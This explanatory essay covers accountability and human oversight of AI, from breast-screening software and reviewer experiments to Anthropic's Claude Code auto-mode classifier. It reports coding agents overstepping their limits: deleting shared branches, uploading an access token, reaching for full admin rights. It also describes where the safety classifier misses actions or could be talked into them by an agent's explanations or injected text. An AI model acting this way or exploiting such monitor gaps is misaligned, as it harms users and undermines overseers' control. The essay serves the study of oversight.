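Most legal experts regard AI that assists a doctor as a tool and the doctor as responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Japan's health ministry stated this position officially in 2018. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, which discusses the Japanese rule, describes a hypothetical doctor who suspects an abnormality but drops the finding because the AI reports none. If the abnormality was real, the doctor is still responsible for the result under that rule. A doctor can therefore be liable for following the software as well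 as for overruling it. As AI improves, courts may also find doctors negligent for not using it.

The hospital, as the radiologist's employer, would usually be liable for her carelessness. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it gave one radiologist too many images to read properly or dropped the second reader without good evidence that this was safe. This second kind of claim fits the example better, because it concerns the decision to have only one radiologist read the woman's images, though MASAI would make it hard to win.

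Suing the maker is even harder. The woman would have to show that the software performed worse than it should have, and a single missed cancer does not prove that. ScreenPoint tells its customers to expect cancer in about one in every 4,000 mammograms in the lowest risk category, so software that sometimes misses a cancer is performing as the company said it would. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that it is often impossible to see how such software reached its result, so it is difficult to prove what caused the error. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, observed that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

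One proposal is to divide accountability by how independently the software works. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, the clinician is liable when a tool only assists, and the developer is liable when a tool works on its own and the hospital uses it correctly. That would make the developer mainly responsible for a mammogram that no radiologist read. The distinction is hard to apply to MASAI, where Transpara assisted the radiologist who read the image, but its score alone determined whether a second radiologist would read it too. The first radiologist could ask colleagues for help, but only with cases she had found doubtful.

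The same review favours strict liability shared among the parties. There are good reasons to give makers a larger share than they have now. A maker can test its software on far more images than any radiologist could read, learn from mistakes at many hospitals, and correct them everywhere with one update. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI causes harm, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

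An experiment outside medicine suggests another reason. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system itself. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, participants often moved its share to the user and the victim. In a hospital, the user would be the radiologist. A rule that made the company answer for its software would let jurors assign that share to the company, which is more sensible than shifting it to the radiologist or the patient.

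Makers can reasonably object that paying for every cancer their software scored too low would make them insurers against a disease that no test always detects. They could protect themselves by charging hospitals more or by making the software flag more images, which would send more healthy women for biopsies. The screening service, not the maker, decided to drop the second radiologist, and it kept the savings.

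It would be fairer for each party to answer for its own decisions. If the software misses more cancers than its maker promised, the maker should pay. If it performs as promised, the screening service that replaced a second reader with a score should compensate women who can show that the change probably harmed them, and it could fund this from what it saves by paying for 44% fewer readings. The radiologist should answer for missing what a competent colleague would have seen in the same image, given the same score and the same amount of time.

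## Experiments on what reviewers are shown

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists saw the software's risk score before they read a mammogram and saw its marks only afterwards. Whoever plans a reviewer's job chooses what appears on the screen, in what order, and which responses the reviewer can give. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how these choices affect which errors people catch and how responsible they feel when something goes wrong.

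### Overseeing a drone with one option or six

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone that flew itself. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each one, a sound warned that the drone was in trouble, for example because its battery was low or trees were ahead. Ten seconds later, six possible actions replaced the video: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at another location. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

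One group could pick any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone and the AI never removed it, so people with a single option only had to click it.

In the tenth video, the drone crashed whatever participants did. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and with matching statements about the system and its developer. They also rated whether they had caused the crash, could have prevented it, could have foreseen it, and understood why it happened.

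People with a single option felt much less responsible than everyone else. There was no significant difference between people with two, four and six options. The researchers report the strength of each effect as H, a statistic that comes from ranking everybody's answers and comparing the groups. Dividing H by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in those ranks that goes with the number of options:

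| What participants judged | H | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Their own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Whether they caused the crash or could have prevented it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Whether they could have foreseen and understood it | 18.56 | 7% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
| The developer's responsibility | Not significant | |

Faas and colleagues found no change in how people judged the AI's developer. Judgements of the AI itself did differ between people with one option and people with six, but the difference was small compared with the change in how people saw themselves. In their abstract, Faas and colleagues write that judgements of neither the AI nor its developer changed.

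The developer's software had in effect made the decision for the one-option group. These participants felt less responsible than the others did, but they held the developer no more responsible. Their judgments left something like a responsibility gap, whether or not philosophers conclude that such gaps exist.

But people can feel more responsible for an outcome without being more responsible for it. Nobody could have saved the tenth drone, yet people with six options felt more responsible for the crash than people with one, presumably because they had chosen something. A company could exploit this by giving its reviewers a second button that does nothing useful. The researchers call such options "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

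### When a monitor narrows the choice

Faas, Bergs and colleagues had already reported the same participants' performance in *Give Me a Choice* (2024). People with one option made far fewer mistakes and decided faster, but cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

This is probably because of how the researchers chose the options. They left in the wrong actions that people had picked most often in an earlier study, so the AI removed mistakes few people would have made and kept the tempting ones. An automated monitor that screens an AI agent's work could easily do the same. If it stops the crude errors and passes on the plausible ones, the reviewer sees cleaner work and has more reason to trust it, even though the remaining errors are the hardest to spot.

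The one-option group's success also depended on the AI being right in all of the first nine videos. If it had removed the correct action in one of them, everybody in that group would have lost the drone, while some people with six options might have saved it. Participants could reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because that would not have saved the drone either.

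People with only one option also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. The difference grew over a session of about 40 minutes, and a real reviewer might do the job for years. Among people who had a choice, each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale went with accuracy about five percentage points higher. Autonomy might make people more careful, or people who are good at the task might just feel more in control of it.

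The participants were not drone operators and nothing real was at stake, so the effects could be much larger or smaller in real work. The experiment also tested only the removal of possible responses. Participants could see which actions the AI had ruled out, whereas the university's mail filter hides most messages from the researcher, so she cannot object to its decisions about them.

### Whether explanations help

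If reviewers tend to go along with software, an obvious remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations, since a bad explanation should help reviewers spot a wrong answer. Many researchers have tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output even though it is wrong.

Early results in medicine were discouraging. In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. The predictions made their diagnoses less accurate, and adding explanations did not significantly restore accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a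 picture of which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the picture was not statistically significant.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a case where explanations do reduce overreliance. They asked 340 people which of four exits a maze led to, and gave them suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and that route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

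The highlighted route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but on mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving a maze that size takes much longer than following a line until it hits a wall. When the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right"), it no longer helped. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a route that turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer.

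Wrong answers from language models are usually harder to spot than wrong answers in a maze, which always leave a visible mark. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers varied what people saw next to the answer. Some saw the model's "reasoning trace", the text it generates before it answers.

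| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the AI is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, and only weakly. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no trace or argument, and they accepted more right answers. People who saw arguments for both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could be chance.

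*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) gives a reason for caution about two-sided explanations. In its experiment, people reported illegal online content with help from an AI. Some had an "evaluative" assistant, which lays out evidence for and against each option instead of defending one. When the AI's advice was too sweeping, people with this assistant marked too much content for removal as often as people with conventional explanations did. Slightly wrong advice reduced people's accuracy more than badly wrong advice did.

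Reviewers' own opinions are a poor guide to which explanations work. In the exam study, participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, although they accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found having explanations more helpful than having none, but they reported using them nearly as often when the AI was wrong (48%) as when it was right (56%).

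### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a reviewer who sees only the result can miss a bad step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs what it does. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

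In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had failed to find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Only three participants noticed, although the log was available. Others found the logs long and repetitive, and several checked only the final answer.

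The team then designed a new display. It listed the requirements of the task, marked each one as met, unknown or contradicted, and showed the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they caught an error, it took them 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

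These numbers are rough because there were so few participants, but the design suggests why confidence might have risen. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of tick in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people write six short programs with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent delivered code with a hidden defect that still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

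Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did at least some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often chose the wrong checks, rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look over its own code.

One of the programs was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Testing a cancelled charge, which sounds just as sensible, would not have revealed the defect. In five cases across all the tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

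Visible failures made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. In two other tasks, the code failed the checks and a comment explained why. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after such a failure, but in only one of 11 when they had completed one trouble-free task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It is consistent with the operator's complacency in Tempe.

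*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors from the output alone, so people have to supervise agents during the work. There is fairly good evidence that reviewing only the output is unreliable, but people who watch an agent all day are also at risk of becoming complacent.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies can be explained by how much work it takes the reviewer to find the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than redoing the task. The highlighted route did that for the big maze. For the small one there was little effort to save, and the written directions were too laborious to follow. Stakes also matter, since participants accepted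 fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This also helps to explain the neurosurgeons' result. A coloured patch on a brain scan shows an expert where the software found something, but she still has to decide whether it is a tumour, as she would without the patch. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalyses two earlier experiments, suggests first finding out what people can do without explanations, so that the explanations can supply what they lack. In one of those experiments, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and there was almost nothing the explanations could add.

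An explanation also has to reflect how the system reached its answer, or at least look different when the answer is wrong. The maze researchers guaranteed a visible difference by drawing every wrong route through a wall. In the exam study, a second AI model wrote the one-sided arguments after the first had answered, so the arguments could be fluent and satisfying without containing any sign of the first model's mistake. Reasoning traces come from the model that gave the answer, but Palod and colleagues cite research showing that a trace can be wrong when the answer is right, and vice versa.

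The time reviewers have also matters. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect, so five more minutes would not turn every miss into a catch. Still, nobody can test for a missing refund in a few seconds, and an explanation longer than a line or two would be useless to a reviewer who has seven seconds to choose an action for a drone.

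How much reviewers can fix also depends on their skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A company that uses agents so that less skilled staff can produce more code may therefore be assigning review to the people least able to do it.

### Slowing reviewers down on purpose

If reviewers accept bad answers because they decide too quickly, a designer can slow them down. The software might withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, or make her wait before seeing it. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions.

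Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these devices reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations. Discussing the experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, and that they also rejected more of the AI's correct advice. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others, and they may not be the reviewers an employer is most worried about.

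A short delay before each approval can add up to more time than one might expect. Suppose the university's researcher approves forty messages an hour and has to wait 15 seconds before each "approve" button works. She loses ten minutes of every hour. If the delay applies only to the five messages that the filter marks as suspicious, she loses 75 seconds, which she might well accept. But then the delay does nothing about the dangerous messages that the filter has judged harmless, where her attention would be most useful.

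A delay also doesn't ensure that the reviewer thinks. Someone who is tired of approving an AI coding agent's requests can wait 15 seconds without considering them and then click. Asking for an opinion first is harder to evade, because the reviewer has to commit to an answer that others can later compare with the outcome. Forming that opinion also takes more time, so an employer that bought the system to save time will be tempted to drop the requirement.

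Employers could also plant a known error now and then and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught it. The coding study offers some support for this. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better aimed but no more frequent. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and knowing about one failed test probably made people suspect a trick. Reviewers at work might resent being tested, though their employer would at least learn whether the review is working.

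### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many policies nevertheless treat a human reviewer as a safeguard without requiring evidence that the reviewer can do the job. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that the vast majority of the evidence shows that people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the presence of a reviewer gives officials false confidence, so they adopt systems that they might have rejected as too unreliable to run alone. If someone is then harmed, the reviewer can be blamed, and the vendor and the policymakers who chose the system face less blame.

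Arizona's treatment of Uber fits this description, although a company rather than a government ran the cars. The state relied on the person behind the wheel, and prosecutors later charged her.

The general evidence has not become much more favourable to reviewers since Green wrote. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Reviewers can still be useful. The programmers who fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects caught problems that had passed every automatic check. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the other 43 would do and whether anyone was relying on the reviewers to find all 71.

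Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, that overseers can introduce errors of their own, and that in some settings the task may be impossible for any human. They respond that organisations should design oversight deliberately, by appointing specific people, training them, giving them enough time, and then judging the arrangement by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. They also distinguish three things people might expect of a reviewer, from easiest to hardest: taking over when the system reaches its limits, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An organisation that only needs a reviewer to take over should not have to prove that the reviewer and system perform better together.

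In another reply, Baum and colleagues propose setting an agent's limits in advance. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. People find monitoring the hardest part to keep up, so the proposal shifts effort to the other parts.

These replies answer Green's first objection better than his second. Well-designed oversight plausibly works better than the usual kind, and the experiments give some hints about how to design it. But good design costs money and slows the work, whereas putting a person in front of a screen is cheap and looks much the same to outsiders. An organisation has little reason to pay for the better version unless somebody demands evidence. Green proposes that agencies be required to show that their form of oversight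 works before they adopt an algorithm, which is close to what his critics want.

Such a test would also change who takes the blame. If a company had planted errors and found that its reviewers caught about 40% of them, it could hardly call a reviewer careless just for missing one. It would have known that most hidden errors would get through and would have to explain why it went ahead.

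## Claude Code: a classifier replaces the user's approval

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test. It showed 1,053 people a request from an AI agent to run a dangerous command, and only about one in seven refused. Anthropic has since given most of the reviewing in Claude Code, its agent for writing software, to a second AI model.

### Why the agent asked before each command

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that does software work on the programmer's computer. If the programmer asks it to fix a slow payment page, it reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs a command to test the change and uses the result to decide what to do next. One task can take dozens of steps.

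The commands are usually the riskiest part. A command is a line of text that the computer carries out at once, and it can delete a folder, install a program or change a company's live database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that these effects may leave no trace in the finished code, so a programmer can review the code carefully and still miss them.

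Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. Agents deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls "overeager" behaviour.

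Claude Code used to read files freely but needed the user's approval before it changed one or ran most commands, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. Anthropic was the designer, and the programmer using it was a reviewer "in the loop". The programmer's employer was the deployer, because it decided which servers and databases the agent could reach.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company concluded that many users were approving by reflex.

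A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve commands without reading them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more useful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they do read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and they have less reason to object to a routine test command.

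The best evidence in Anthropic's data is that users avoid approval prompts when they can. About 62% have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with no prompts.

Programmers admit to careless approval too. Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without looking closely. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%.

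Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people review more closely. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more.

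Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore come from habit or a deadline, and a company could be mistaken to take it as a sign of trust.

Reading approval prompts more carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A user who reads that line carefully learns little more than one who approves it immediately, so it is difficult to call a user careless for approving it,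 even if the file turns out to be harmful.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview and made it the default for most subscribers in August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the normal starting mode on every plan when somebody works with Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Each action goes through these steps:

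1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or her employer has written. A rule can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code it liked.
2. It allows actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can usually inspect and undo later.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, the AI model that replaces the user's approval. A fast filter answers only yes or no, and Anthropic has instructed it to block when in doubt.
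4. If the filter objects, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If it still objects, the action does not run. The agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Nobody outside Anthropic can change the limits of three and 20. When there is no user to ask, as in some automated runs, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

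An Anthropic employee once asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the employee had requested.

As that case shows, the classifier has to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has agreed to it. Anthropic made the rules on agreement strict. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) is not enough unless the user names the branch.

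She can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", but her instruction may be lost when Claude Code condenses earlier messages in a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a permanent rule.

### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions.

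Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might write that a deletion is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier", which could be persuasive but wrong. The exam experiment suggested that one-sided arguments can mislead people in a similar way. The company also withholds the results of actions, because they can contain text from files and web pages that somebody wrote to mislead an AI model.

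In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when its input included the explanations and results. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This design can leave the classifier without the information it needs to assess an action. For example, a user might write "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer. The agent looks up the list of jobs and cancels number 123. The classifier receives the number but not the list, so it cannot determine whether job 123 belongs to the user or to a colleague.

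### Needless blocks and missed dangers

In March 2026 Anthropic measured how often the classifier made each kind of error. The test used 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, and 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
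| Fast filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose agents take 10,000 harmless actions and ten overeager ones. The fast filter alone would block 850 of the harmless actions and miss, on average, 0.7 of the overeager ones. Adding the second look reduces the needless blocks to 40 but raises the average number of misses to 1.7. Anthropic thus lets one more overeager action through in exchange for 810 fewer needless blocks. If overeager actions were ten times as common, avoiding the same 810 blocks would let ten more through.

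A needless block is less disruptive than a needless prompt, because the agent usually finds another way without involving the user. But blocks count towards the limit of 20 per session, after which the prompts return. In a session of entirely harmless actions, the fast filter alone would reach that limit after about 235 actions. With the second look, reaching it would take about 5,000 actions.

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has also changed the model behind the classifier since then.

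In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but took something the user had said as permission. For example, one user told the agent to "clean up the PR", or pull request, which is a package of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge. The classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which tidying up a PR does not obviously include. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

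### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with the agent on a coding project set up for the study and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic later tested the classifier on the same commands.

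The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved and that the testers refused six that the classifier had allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
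| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had kept the human reviewers alongside the classifier and let either one stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. Stopping those six extra commands would have required all 1,053 people to answer every prompt.

The testers also refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, where their help would have been most useful, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A company that adds a human reviewer to a good monitor should therefore not assume that the reviewer will catch the usual share of what the monitor misses.

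Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, and others may not have understood the command.

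Small flaws in the study can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the gap probably overstates the difference in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code. A programmer who could lose a month's work has more reason to read the prompt, and she knows which folder that work is in. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

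The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which a classifier should be good at recognising, whereas many real accidents involve commands that are fine in one project and disastrous in another. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The result has to be read together with the 0.4% from March, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

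### Rules that only the user knows

Outside researchers tested the classifier on much harder cases. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and two rival agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests were deliberately vague. In one, the user asked the agent to delete out-of-date files from a set of experiments. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the user did not mention this limit. An agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and its checker approved.

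Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of the 24 forbidden actions that its agent attempted (46%) and 19 of the 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference that could be due to chance. The checkers in the other two products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, caught 7% and 20% of forbidden actions.

The classifier was also inconsistent. In three tests on the same 24 forbidden actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

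These figures are compatible with Anthropic's. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No human or automated reviewer could have applied such a rule without already knowing it.

When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the request saying which files or jobs the agent could touch, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the same forbidden actions and blocked 2% of the permitted ones. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with that sentence included, none attempted a forbidden action, and Claude Code reached the right final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

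With a stronger model as the classifier, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused to do the second check and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The study also helps to show how hiding the results of actions leads to mistakes. In a separate comparison, the researchers told nine models which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel, then had them judge its cancellations. The models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they could not see the agent's earlier results, and 4% when they could. Anthropic may still be right to hide the results, because they can carry misleading text, but it then has to accept more mistakes of this kind.

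A user would find such a sentence harder to write than the researchers did, because the researchers took theirs from the answer key. A user may not think of the rule until the agent breaks it. But writing one sentence about whose files the agent may delete takes a few seconds, far less time than approving every command.

Nobody in this study asked people to review the ambiguous actions. A user who knew that a file belonged to her colleague might do much better than Anthropic's testers if the prompt showed whose file it was and she read the prompt.

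### Speed and harm in real work

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious from about the level of deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

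Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and Anthropic does not say what share of sessions in each mode was flagged. Suppose its systems flagged one auto-mode session in 100 but only one manual session in 300. Serious harm would then have occurred in about 24 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions and 21 of every 100,000 manual ones, so auto mode would have had no advantage.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's website, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works well. The comparison is consistent with auto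 mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the test with 1,053 people.

The effect on speed is easier to believe. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. The agent could not have produced them overnight if it had stopped to ask him to approve its first command.

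Among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Some of them may already have been more productive, and pull requests vary in size. Someone also has to review the extra code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Some of the time programmers save on permission prompts may therefore become review work for their colleagues, who face the same temptation to approve without reading.

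### Who answers for a miss

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up the old branches". On the shared server, the agent deletes a branch that holds two weeks of a colleague's work. The classifier should have blocked this but misclassified the deletion as authorized by the request.

Under manual approval, there would have been a record of the programmer clicking "approve", and her manager would probably have blamed her. If the prompt was her 60th of the day and showed only a line of code, she would have been close to a moral crumple zone. In auto mode she never saw the command and had no time to stop it, so she cannot be at fault for failing to review it.

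She did make some earlier decisions. She wrote a vague request, and she could have added that only her own branches were old enough to delete. She could also have switched to manual approval, although she may never have decided against it. Anthropic picked the starting mode, and accepting a default is much less of a choice than turning off a safeguard.

Her employer had better safeguards available. It could have forbidden the agent to delete anything on the shared server, kept backups, or turned auto mode off for everyone. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, and a manager at the health company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Such rules work even when the programmer is tired or hurried. If the employer gave the agent access to the only copy of valuable work, it deserves a good part of the blame.

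Anthropic made most of the remaining decisions, including what information the classifier receives, how to balance needless blocks against failures to block harmful actions, and when to bring the user back in. Like the maker of the breast-screening software, it is also better placed than its customers to find and correct faults.

Anthropic has been fairly open about auto mode's limits. When the preview launched, *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might let risky actions through if the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. The same month, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checked every command. Five months later, it made auto mode the default because it had found that typical users do not check carefully.

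The new default protects the many users who approve actions without reading them, but it removes a check for the few who do read, unless they switch back. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it. This seems a reasonable way to set a default, as long as the users who do read know that it has changed.

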